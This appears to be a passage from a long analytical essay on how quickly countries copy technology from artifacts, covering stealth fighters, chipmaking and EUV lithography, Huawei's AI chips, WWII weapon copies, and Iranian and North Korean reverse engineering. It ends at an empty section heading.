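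China had far more outside help with its stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from American defence networks, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, bought foreign engines and radars to study, and hired engineers who had worked for Western firms. Work on the J-20 began in the late 1990s, and the air force commissioned it in 2017. The American F-22 had also taken about twenty years, so China saved no time. The Gillis judged the J-20 inferior as well. Small wings near the nose made it easier to see on radar, its engines were too weak, and Chinese media reported faults in its flight control software.

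They also found little financial saving. They compare an estimated $100–120 million for each J-20 with about $143 million for an F-22 and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, although those figures give 16 to 30 percent. The comparison covers only the price of one aircraft and doesn't measure what China saved on development.

Perhaps their most striking evidence concerns a country rebuilding its own aircraft. America stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and a later study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion. The country had the drawings and had stored the tooling, and many of the people who had built the aircraft were presumably still working. But it would have had to refurbish the tooling, approve suppliers again and redesign obsolete parts, which would cost money even if nobody had forgotten how to build the aircraft.

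Germany may have copied faster than China because it started closer to the leader, so the difference in complexity might explain less of the gap than the Gillis suppose. Germany in 1906 already had some of the best steel and chemical firms in the world. The Gillis don't really rule out this explanation. They point out that China's economy grew by about 3,000 percent from 1991 to 2017 and Germany's by 88 percent from 1890 to 1916, as though this made China's task easier, but growth on that scale also shows how far behind China was when it started.

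Comparing copies made by one country at different times is a little better. China took four or five years to fly its copy of the MiG-21 in the 1960s. In the 2000s, it took about four years to build prototypes of its version of the Su-27, a far more complicated aircraft. By then, Chinese engineers were more skilled and had just spent years assembling the original Su-27. Two aircraft can't settle the matter, especially since one flew with imported engines. But they suggest that the copying lag depends on how far the machine is beyond what the copier can already make, and that growing complexity lengthens the lag only when the copier's skills don't keep up.

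### Critics and replies

Robert Farley, a political scientist who accepted much of the argument, objected in The Diplomat that the dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, while stealth came out of new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the same kind of ship before Britain built one. Farley suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel to the dreadnought, since they also combine existing parts, and China seemed to have mastered them more fully than stealth.

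The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). They wrote that battleships were the most complex weapons of their day, and that the dreadnought relied on turbines and fire-control instruments that had only just become usable at sea. They also argued that the F-22 itself rearranged existing technology, since its stealth improved on the F-117's and its engines on those of the 1970s. This is a fair answer to the charge of a mismatch. But if both weapons recombined existing technology, Farley's example of guided weapons is harder to dismiss, because it would show that a modern recombination can spread quickly.

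Farley also thought they had neglected law and trade. Export controls and patents keep knowledge from spreading however hard the technology is to copy, and legitimate arms deals may spread it better than hacking does. China's record supports him on trade. The J-5 and the licensed Su-27s each gave China a production line that it later built on, while it is hard to name a part of the J-20 that China needed stolen files to make.

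Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues took up the dispute in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the Gillis' article. Michael Horowitz had earlier argued that particular technologies are not difficult to copy, and that weapons become easier to steal as armed forces rely more on commercial technology. The Gillis answer that the hardest parts of a fighter have no commercial equivalent. Saunders and Wiseman found some support for both views in China. Commercial computing gave fighter designers better tools and electronics, but civil and military aircraft came from separate enterprises that shared very little.

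Farley also argued that China was second only to America in stealth. The Gillis replied, again in The Diplomat, that second place means little in a contest between aircraft and radar, where a tiny flaw can decide who sees whom first. They were probably right about fighters, but their reply doesn't apply to most industrial machines, which don't have to outperform an opponent's. A copied lathe that is slightly less precise than the original can still make most of the same parts, and an industry that needs lathes can start growing with it. The Gillis use "imitation" to mean matching the best weapon in the world, which is a much higher standard than the imitation bound requires.

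### The J-20 and J-35 since 2019

The Gillis predicted that China would not easily match America's advanced weapons any time soon, though it might eventually. The forecast has held up poorly on numbers. America built fewer than 200 F-22s. Outside estimates in 2025 put China's J-20 fleet at around 300, and an undated opinion article in National Security Journal describes J-20 output as far beyond the F-22's. China publishes no production figures, so the estimates are rough. The engine problem has also eased. In 2018 three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew on Russian engines, but by 2021 China was displaying the aircraft with Chinese ones.

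China has since added another stealth fighter, the J-35, with versions for the air force and for aircraft carriers. A forerunner flew in 2012, the air force version appeared in public in November 2024, and the naval version was flying from a carrier in 2025. The number of J-35s built is even less certain than the number of J-20s.

America is still well ahead in total output. In June 2025, Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* reported that there were more American F-35s than all other fighters of that generation combined. It also said the J-20 entered service twelve years after the F-22, a much longer gap than the three to five years Germany took to respond to the dreadnought.

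Performance is harder to judge, because the J-20 and J-35 have not been in combat and their radar signatures are secret. Much of the Gillis' case against the J-20 relied on photographs and anonymous reports of early aircraft, and later ones may be considerably better. Superior technology may also matter less than either side assumes. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis that found Chinese experts give too much credit to the technology itself. According to the analysis, American stealth aircraft succeeded because commanders used them as one part of a larger air campaign, which no one could have learned by measuring an F-117.

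## Copying chips and the machines that make them

Engineers can photograph nearly the whole design of a chip and still be unable to make one. Measuring a jet engine blade was much easier than making it, and the difference is even greater for a chip.

### Photographs and yield

Factories make chips in batches on a disc of silicon called a wafer. They lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating and etch away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves bare. Over hundreds of steps like these, they build up the transistors and then the wiring between them.

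A copier can strip a chip one layer at a time and photograph each layer. An ordinary microscope was good enough for the chips of the 1970s, but modern chips need an electron microscope. American chip designers knew that their work was being copied this way. In the 1980s, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation put a message in bad Russian on one of their processors, about caring enough to steal the very best.

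The photographs show the layout, and other instruments can identify the materials. But the finished chip doesn't show how hot each furnace was, which gases flowed through it and for how long, or how the factory cleaned the wafer between steps. These settings have to be almost perfect because there are so many steps. If each of 500 steps leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, about 61 percent survive them all, but if each step leaves 99 percent undamaged, fewer than 1 percent do.

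The share of chips that work is called the yield, and it depends heavily on size. If fatal defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the yield of a chip with area *A* is

*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives an example based on a phone chip of 137 mm² made by the Chinese company Huawei. If 70 percent of those chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² chips working. A wafer would give about 30 times as many good small chips as good large ones. (Designers can soften this by including spare circuits, so that one defect doesn't always ruin a chip.)

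Raising the yield takes time, because engineers may not learn whether a change worked until the wafer is finished. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that the memory goes into. Factories start new batches constantly and inspect wafers along the way, so they don't have to wait five months to learn whether each change worked. But a fault that shows up only in finished chips can delay the copying by months each time.

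### Soviet copies of American computers

In 1962 a Moscow institute began copying the SN51, a family of simple Texas Instruments circuits with a few dozen components each, from American samples. It needed three years to develop the copies and set up pilot production. The factory then needed another two years to make them to military standards.

The best-known Soviet copying programme in computing targeted the IBM System/360, a family of mainframes that could all run the same software. In December 1967 the Soviet government decided to build compatible machines, and other Eastern bloc countries joined in. For the most part, the engineers reproduced the instruction set, which IBM described in published manuals, rather than tracing IBM's circuits. They built the hardware from their own chips, many of them copied from another Texas Instruments family.

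| Original | First sold | Copy | In production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1972 | 7 years |
| IBM System/370 | 1971 | Second ES series | 1977 | 6 years |
| Intel 8080 processor | 1974 | K580IK80 | 1977–79 | 3–5 years |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | K1810VM86 | About 1985 | 7 years |
| Intel 80286 | 1982 | U80601 (East German) | 1989 | 7 years |

The gap hardly changed for mainframes and widened for processors. It also mattered more than it would have for most machines, because chips were improving so fast. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a copier four years behind the leader makes chips with a quarter as many transistors, and one seven years behind makes chips with about one-eleventh as many.

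These gaps are longer than the time it took to copy the machines. The ES-1020 went into production a little over four years after the government's decision, so more than two years of its seven-year gap had passed before the project began.

### Did copying keep the Soviet Union behind?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra regarded the Soviet decision to copy IBM as the greatest American victory of the Cold War. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, a fast computer of the 1960s, opposed it at the time. The argument against copying is that a copier can't start until there is something to copy, and by then the original maker is working on the next model. The programme also took engineers away from Soviet designs that might have done better.

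An argument for copying IBM's System/360 was that a compatible machine could run its existing software. The operating system had taken something like 5,000 person-years to write, and customers had written their own programs for it. A better computer of Soviet design would have had very little software.

The usual reply to Dijkstra is that Soviet computers were late because the supplier base was weak. Factories lacked pure chemicals, clean rooms and accurate equipment, and Western export controls made these hard to buy. Soviet engineers would have needed the same things for original designs. The Elbrus-1, a high-performance computer with its own architecture, took most of the 1970s to develop.

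An American copy of the Intel 8080 is better evidence for the reply. In 1973 engineers photographed an early sample of the chip and worked out its circuits from about 400 pictures. AMD was making the copy by 1975, about a year after Intel began selling the original. AMD's engineers had a head start because the sample predated the launch, and it isn't clear when the Soviet engineers began. But AMD could also buy much the same equipment and materials as Intel, and it already used a similar manufacturing process.

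Copying guarantees some delay, but AMD's example suggests that it could have been a year or two. The rest of the Soviet gap probably had more to do with factories. Dijkstra may still have been right about the best Soviet designers, who might have gotten more out of poor components if they had not had to follow IBM.

### A prototype built with ASML's former engineers

China's supplier base has a narrower gap. Its toolmakers do well in equipment for etching wafers and depositing films, but they are far behind in lithography, the step that projects the pattern. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print most advanced Chinese chips use 193-nanometre light.

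Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and costs around $250 million. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the EUV light. The mirrors that focus this light take months to produce, according to Zeiss, the German company that makes them.

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The sources described the machine as crude but able to generate EUV light, though it had not yet made a working chip. The team had failed to match the size of ASML's machine and instead built one many times larger, which fills almost a whole factory floor.

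The team had more than the machine itself to work from, because it included former ASML engineers with tacit knowledge that measuring the machine could not have supplied. The sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without these engineers, some of whom worked under false names. China had begun recruiting semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology.

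The project also used parts from older ASML machines, parts made by ASML's suppliers, and export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates did some conventional reverse engineering, taking components apart and putting them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who succeeded received a bonus.

The copiers may never have had a complete EUV machine to study. *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, cites an ASML list of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China. ASML was responding to American suspicions that it had broken export rules, so it had a reason to be emphatic. If the list is right, the copiers had to rely on former employees and loose parts instead of a complete machine.

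### Where the lithography programme stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, there was still no public evidence that the prototype had made a working chip. In July, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* described the prototype as years from production. James's August review of China's toolmakers, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), likewise found an EUV prototype and no chips. In October, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu publicly confirmed that China was working on EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

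That autumn, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a 15-watt prototype light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimated that the source was three to five years from mass production. The main problems were power and long-term stability. ASML's machines entered volume production with sources of about 250 watts, and a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to give a wafer the same dose of light. ASML needed roughly five or six years to raise its own sources from around 10 watts to 250, so that timetable is possible but leaves little room for delays. The source in the Shenzhen machine may be more or less powerful than this one.

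The published dates look further apart than they are, because they refer to different milestones.

| Whose estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Light source ready for commercial use | 2029–31 |
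| Epoch AI | Chinese-made advanced lithography machines | Probably after 2030 |

Outside experts are more pessimistic about a machine that a chipmaker would want to buy. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports doubts that China can develop one within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade America and its allies that export controls were pointless. *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind. Fouquet has a commercial interest in this estimate, since he also argues that ASML should be allowed to keep selling China its older machines.

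ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips made with EUV came out in 2019. At that pace, a prototype from early 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043. If China took 70% as long, the average for imitators in Mansfield's sample, the chips would arrive in about 2038, though that average is a very rough guide. China also already knows that EUV works, which ASML spent much of those 18 years finding out. A few working chips could come many years before commercial production, so the 2030 target is not absurd.

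The older DUV machines give some idea of what follows a prototype. Potkin's source said that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the machines still needed more testing. ASML had sold its first immersion machines about twenty years earlier, and James puts its current output at 130 lithography machines a year. Even the Chinese DUV machine may depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, the supply of diverted lenses could limit production long before factory capacity does.

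Chinese chipmakers can make some advanced chips without EUV by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines, though this adds steps, raises costs and lowers the yield. According to Epoch AI, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, is using a process for its next generation that fits 224 million. For many purposes, using chips with half the density is much better than waiting for a copied EUV machine.

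### A working design and chips in volume

Huawei had a working AI chip well before Chinese factories could make it in large numbers. It designs its Ascend chips itself, so they are not copies, but they let us look at manufacturing separately from design. Someone who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had got around export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company.

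Many of the finished chips went to a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite pictures of the cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascends were running there. Together these had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

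Buildings and electricity do not seem to be the main obstacle. China has abundant energy, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a running record of the site, shows that the site's capacity roughly doubled between May and August 2026 as one more building opened. Chips are scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so together they would provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's chips.

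Yield has already influenced Huawei's designs. The 910C had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's, would now make most of them. At the defect density in the phone-chip example, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies.

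The tightest limit in 2026 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascend processors will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower type, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this to close the gap in computing power between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. The total gap would therefore be roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so it would only halve even though Huawei's relative memory supply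 improved more than sixfold.

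## Simple weapons copied within months

Fuel cans, mortars and cheap submachine guns are far easier to copy than lithography machines. In the Second World War, armies could get copies into production within about a year of deciding they wanted them, and sometimes much sooner. Making enough of them often took longer.

### The German fuel can

Before the war, the German army secretly stockpiled 20-litre steel petrol cans, later called jerrycans. Each had two pressed halves welded together, a cap that opened without tools, and a lining that let soldiers use it for either petrol or water. British soldiers had thin tinplate cans they called flimsies. General Auchinleck, who commanded British forces in North Africa, estimated that 30 percent of the petrol was lost on the way to the user.

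Paul Pleiss, an American engineer, took three jerrycans out of Germany in 1939 under the car he and a German colleague were driving to India. According to Invention & Technology's *The Little Can That Could* (1987), the colleague also gave him the complete manufacturing specifications, so this was not a case of copying from the object alone.

One of Pleiss's cans reached London in the second half of 1940. According to Key Military's *How the humble Jerrycan helped the allies to win World War Two*, the Pressed Steel Company at Cowley copied it exactly, but output grew slowly in 1941 and 1942 because workers needed 15 to 20 minutes to weld each can by hand. At that rate, welding two million cans takes 500,000 to 670,000 hours, or a year's work for 200 to 270 welders each working 2,500 hours.

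Accounts differ on when the cans reached the desert. Key Military puts more than two million there as British troops prepared for the Battle of El Alamein in October 1942. Invention & Technology says two million arrived in early 1943. That article was written by an American officer who passed through Cairo shortly before the battle and found that the only jerrycans the British there had were captured ones. President Roosevelt told Congress in 1944 that British troops had captured the cans in the desert, factories in Britain had copied them, and the army had enough petrol by El Alamein, according to a Times report summarised in *D-Day for jerry cans* (2012). The officer was writing 45 years later about events he had taken part in, but he was there, and Roosevelt had a reason to credit an ally. If the officer was right, large deliveries began more than two years after the sample reached London.

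Car-makers already had suitable presses. Austin made 600,000 jerrycans on presses that had shaped car bodies, according to Commercial Motor's *Austin's Big Contribution to the Fighting Services*. By late 1944 Britain had supplied more than seven million cans to American forces, and by the end of the war in Europe the Allies had scattered about 21 million across the continent.

The United States received its sample in the summer of 1940 and made a worse can. Army engineers kept the size, shape and handles, but they replaced the main weld with rolled seams, which tend to leak, left out the lining and fitted a closure that needed a wrench. According to Questmasters, a hobby site, building the can in three pieces suited American manufacturing practice. The army developed a better cap in 1942 and tested it in 1943, but never made it standard. It was not buying any cans when the tests ended, according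 to an account quoted in Dan's *What do I have here?*, a thread on a forum for military-vehicle collectors. The engineers had the original, so the copy was worse because of their choices, not because they lacked information.

Even millions of cans were not always enough. In August 1944 the armies in France had fuel behind the lines, but for a time they could not move enough of it forward because soldiers had lost so many cans.

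### A rocket launcher and a mortar

German troops captured American bazookas, shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket launchers, in Tunisia in November 1942. American factories had been making them for only about five months. The German version, the Panzerschreck, was in production in 1943. German engineers adapted the design, enlarging the bore from 60 mm to 88 mm, and saved work by reusing the warhead of another German launcher.

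They also sent it to the troops before it was comfortable to use. The rocket was still burning when it left the tube, so soldiers had to wear gloves, a poncho and a gas mask. An official shield arrived only in February 1944.

German factories made roughly 50,000 Panzerschrecks in 1943 and 240,000 in 1944. Their wartime total of almost 315,000 was about 70 percent of American bazooka production. Germany seems to have taken longer to go from a captured launcher to first production than from first production to tens of thousands of launchers.

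Germany took longer to copy the Soviet 120 mm mortar, although it changed the design much less. German troops encountered the mortar, itself developed from a French one of 1935, after invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. Engineers designed the German version, the Granatwerfer 42, in 1942, and factories made 8,461 between 1943 and 1945, or about 300 a month. The barrels of the two mortars differed in length by about 5 mm, and both mortars weighed 280 kg in action. Meanwhile, the German army used captured Soviet mortars, which probably made the copy less urgent. The time between capture and production is therefore a poor measure of how fast German engineers could have worked.

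### The Sten, copied when Germany was losing

Britain introduced the Sten submachine gun in 1941 because it needed huge numbers of cheap guns. Small, scattered workshops made many of the parts, so German workshops could copy the gun too. German forces had captured Stens by 1942, but they had better guns of their own and did not copy the Sten until late 1944.

The arms company Mauser then made a batch of very close copies, down to the British markings. The MP 3008, a cheaper adaptation, followed in early 1945. Its most visible change was a magazine that pointed down instead of sideways. Planners wanted roughly a million, but factories probably finished only about 10,000 before Germany surrendered. Copying the gun took months at most, but Germany was running out of the factories, transport and time it needed to produce large numbers.

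### A missile stuck in a fighter

A guided missile is much harder to copy. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired American Sidewinder heat-seeking missiles at Chinese MiG-17s. In the usual account, one missile hit without exploding and the pilot flew home with it stuck in his aircraft. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, though the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later complained that the Chinese had stalled for months and that part of the guidance system was missing.

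The Soviet copy, the K-13, came from a bureau led by I. I. Toropov, whose team had earlier copied the B-29's remotely controlled guns. It entered service in about 1960, roughly two years after the capture, and an improved version went into large-scale production a year or two later. The Americans had needed most of a decade to develop the Sidewinder. The K-13 was a close copy, but its designers may not have worked from the captured missile alone. Some writers believe that a Swedish spy, Stig Wennerström, supplied documents on the Sidewinder, while Soviet accounts emphasize the missile from China.

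The Sidewinder was unusually simple for a guided missile. It had few moving parts, and people often compared its electronics to those of a household radio. Soviet factories were already making other air-to-air missiles. China later received a licence to build the K-13, but even with Soviet documents it seems not to have approved its own version until about 1967. Its factories had much less experience with this kind of work.

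### LUCAS

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS) is an American one-way attack drone that resembles Iran's Shahed-136, which relies on foreign parts. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed LUCAS, and it costs about $35,000, according to Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025).

The United States had captured the Shahed several years earlier (DroneXL, 2025), but LUCAS began as a practice target for American troops learning to shoot Shaheds down. Sandboxx reports that Pentagon officials then noticed that the target would make a cheap weapon, and that about 12 months of development and testing followed. SOAA's *The Rise of America’s LUCAS Drone* gives 18 months from concept to development, perhaps because that figure includes some of the work on the target.

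The Pentagon showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025. In December, Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, announced its first LUCAS squadron, and a crew launched a LUCAS from the USS Santa Barbara on 16 December. Central Command confirmed that its forces first used LUCAS in combat during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Air Data News. DroneXL (2026) dates that first use to 28 February 2026.

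Central Command's description of LUCAS as "modeled after" the Shahed is probably more accurate than "clone," the word many journalists use. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says LUCAS is most likely an armed version of SpektreWorks' FLM 136 target drone, which had to be a realistic stand-in for a Shahed. Designers of a stand-in have to match the original's shape and performance, but they can use whatever engine, electronics and materials they can easily buy, so they can skip most of the materials and process stages.

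It is unclear how many LUCAS drones SpektreWorks has built. Robotics Press' *LUCAS public unveil by Pentagon*, a weak source, mentions an initial production contract of $30 million, which would pay for at most about 860 drones at the stated price.

In November 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for new ways to make LUCAS drones. It awarded Machina Labs, a California robotics company, $9 million to prove that robots could build them at remote sites (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). Machina also has to develop and qualify a metal airframe for a new drone of this class (Singsit 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*). Changing how a drone is made can require some testing to be repeated, even when the design is familiar.

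### Copying time and production time

The times below are approximate, and some include months when nobody was trying to copy anything.

| Item | Relation to the original | From getting the original to first production or service | From there to large output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British jerrycan | Exact copy | About a year or less | One to two years, for two million |
| Panzerschreck | Adaptation | Under a year | Months, for about 50,000 |
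| Granatwerfer 42 | Close copy | One and a half to two years | About 300 a month on average |
| MP 3008 | Adaptation | Over two years, nearly all of it before anyone decided to copy | Never |
| K-13 | Close copy | About two years | One or two years |
| LUCAS | Modelled on the original | Several years, including 12 to 18 months of development | No confirmed date |

Production of the British can took longer than copying it because hand welding was slow. The MP 3008 never reached large output. For the Panzerschreck, and probably the K-13, copying took longer than production. Panzerschreck production could start quickly because German industry in 1943 was already making other anti-tank weapons in quantity, and Germany badly wanted more.

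### Why these copies were quick

Simple weapons are quicker to copy because they have fewer parts to measure, but their loose tolerances probably save more time. If a part still works when its dimensions are off by up to half a millimetre, engineers can guess its tolerances, whereas they would have to work out those of a gear or a jet engine.

The materials were mostly ordinary too. An exception was the jerrycan's lining, which came from a material developed for beer barrels and was one of the features the Americans left out. Factories that made car bodies already had sheet steel and people who knew how to press and weld it. They therefore started with much of the tacit knowledge they needed, while the copiers of lasers and turbine blades had to acquire theirs.

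In wartime, armies also accepted weapons that a peacetime buyer would have rejected, such as a launcher that could burn its user. That saved time before production but left some soldiers with more dangerous weapons. Low standards don't as easily explain how quickly the K-13 and LUCAS were developed, because the Soviet Union and the United States were not fighting for survival at the time.

Another reason the missile and the drone were quick to test is that each unit has to work only once. A missile's flight lasts well under a minute and a one-way drone's lasts hours, so engineers can test a whole service life in a day. By the same arithmetic as for the gears, 22 flights without a failure would give 90 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the drones work. Twenty-two LUCAS drones would cost $770,000, at $35,000 each.

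Industrial machines rarely have this advantage. A factory needs a lathe to keep working for years, and a copier can check whether its bearings will last that long only by running it for a long time or relying on accelerated tests. An expanding industry could probably copy its cans, brackets, housings and simple hand tools about as fast as wartime factories copied the jerrycan, but these cases are a poor guide to how fast it could copy the machines that make them.

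## Weapons copying in Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea are imperfect modern tests of artifact-only copying. The makers of the weapons they want have mostly refused to help, and sanctions restrict what they can buy, but both countries have kept finding parts and teachers abroad. Both governments also have reasons to exaggerate what they can make. The cases still show which weapons a sanctioned country can copy within a few years and which take it decades.

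### The Toophan missile

The Toophan is an Iranian copy of the TOW, an American anti-tank missile. The United States sold Iran TOWs before the 1979 revolution, and Iran had workshops to repair them, according to The National Interest's *Iran Has Its Own Reverse-Engineered TOW Missile*. Small Arms Defense Journal traces the Toophan to licensed production of the TOW in the 1970s. Either way, Iranian technicians already knew the missile well when they lost American support. The Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to get about 2,000 more TOWs in 1985 and 1986, in what became the Iran-Contra affair.

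Akarinohon's *Toophan 5*, an encyclopaedia entry, reports that the missile appeared on Iranian television in March 1987 and that production began by early 1988. Production thus began about nine years after the revolution and a little over seven years after Iraq's invasion made anti-tank missiles urgent. The date of the order to copy the missile is not public, so copying may have taken much less time.

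The Toophan clearly exists in quantity. Small Arms Defense Journal notes that a shipment was intercepted on its way to the Gulf of Aden in 2015, and that militias in Syria and Iraq have used the missile. Its parts generally fit a TOW, though several writers rate its quality below the original's.

### Fighters derived from the F-5

The evidence for Iran's copied fighters is much weaker. Before the revolution, Iran bought hundreds of F-5s, a light American fighter, and it has since announced several aircraft based on that design. The Azarakhsh reportedly flew in 1997 and the Saeqeh in 2004, and Iran unveiled the Kowsar in 2018. Officials presented them as Iranian products, but outside analysts quickly pointed out that the Kowsar looked almost exactly like the two-seat F-5.

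These aircraft fly, but that doesn't show whether Iran built new airframes or rebuilt old ones. The number of aircraft is better evidence. A working production line should have enlarged the fleet by now, but observers have seen only a handful of each type. Iran has also kept trying to buy fighters from Russia.

The engine took longer still. The F-5 uses the J85, a small General Electric jet engine designed in the 1950s. Iranian mechanics had maintained J85s since the 1960s, but Iran did not display the Owj, apparently a copy, until 2016.

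### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. On 11 May 2014, 29 months later, it displayed a copy beside the captured aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Iran has flown its version of the captured U.S. stealthy RQ-170 drone* (2014). On 10 November, 35 months after the capture, the state news agency quoted General Amir Ali Hajizadeh as saying that a copy had flown and that film would follow, according to TradeArabia's *Iranian-built copy of US drone takes first flight* (2014). A video appeared two days later.

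A display model proves very little, since a workshop can reproduce a drone's outer shape without the equipment inside it. The video is better evidence that something of that shape flew, but it could not show whether the copy was stealthy or had sensors comparable to the original's.

Iran also planned to have four copies of the RQ-170 drone in service by March 2015, according to AIN's *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone* (2014). More than four years later, Mitzer and Oliemans (2019) still listed the copy, called the Simorgh, as a prototype.

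Iran may have had more success with simplified versions. Jeremy Binnie of Janes, a defence publisher, describes a family of supposedly armed drones derived from the RQ-170 and also named Saeqeh, like the fighter. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed from Syria, and the Israelis identified the wreckage as a derivative of the RQ-170. Iran was therefore using a drone based on the captured one within about six years, though probably not a faithful copy.

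### From Egyptian Scuds to the Hwasong-5

North Korea practised copying smaller weapons before it tried ballistic missiles. Bermudez (1999), in *A History of Ballistic Missile Development in the DPRK*, writes that the country began making a copy of a Soviet anti-tank missile in 1975. It probably acquired a newer anti-tank missile and a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile from Egypt in 1974, and had copies of both in service by the late 1970s.

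North Korea then wanted the Scud-B, a Soviet ballistic missile with a range of about 300 km. The Soviet Union would not supply it, but Egypt had fallen out with Moscow and sent at least two. In return, North Korea agreed to help Egypt build its own missiles, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*.

Historians disagree about when the Scuds arrived:

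- Bermudez gives 1979 or 1980.
- Elleman and Werk (2016), in *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?*, allow any time from 1976 to 1981.
- Wertz and Lewis (2013), in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, cite American government documents that date the transfer to 1982 or 1983.
- The Korean scholar 장 (2014) quotes a defector who said 1981. He also quotes a sympathetic visitor to North Korea's weapons museum, where a film claimed that the country had built its own version, the Hwasong-5, by April 1981.

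Most accounts put the first test flight of North Korea's Scud copy in April 1984. Depending on when the country got its first Scud, copying it could have taken anywhere from about one year to eight.

In Bermudez's account, which became the standard one, North Korean engineers finished prototypes by early 1984 and launched six that year, three of which failed. Production started slowly in 1985 and reached full scale in 1986. In June 1987 Iran agreed to buy 90 to 100 missiles as part of a $500 million arms deal, and in 1988 it fired about 77 at Iraqi cities over 52 days. CSIS's *Hwasong-5* estimates that North Korea built about 300 in all.

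Even on this account, North Korea had more than the original missile to work from when it developed the Hwasong-5. China gave training and advice on engines, metals and airframes, and supplied machine tools. Bermudez also thinks the 1984 prototypes probably flew with engines and guidance systems taken from Soviet Scuds. If so, those flights showed that North Korea could build the body of the missile, and the first complete copy came later.

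### Schiller's objection

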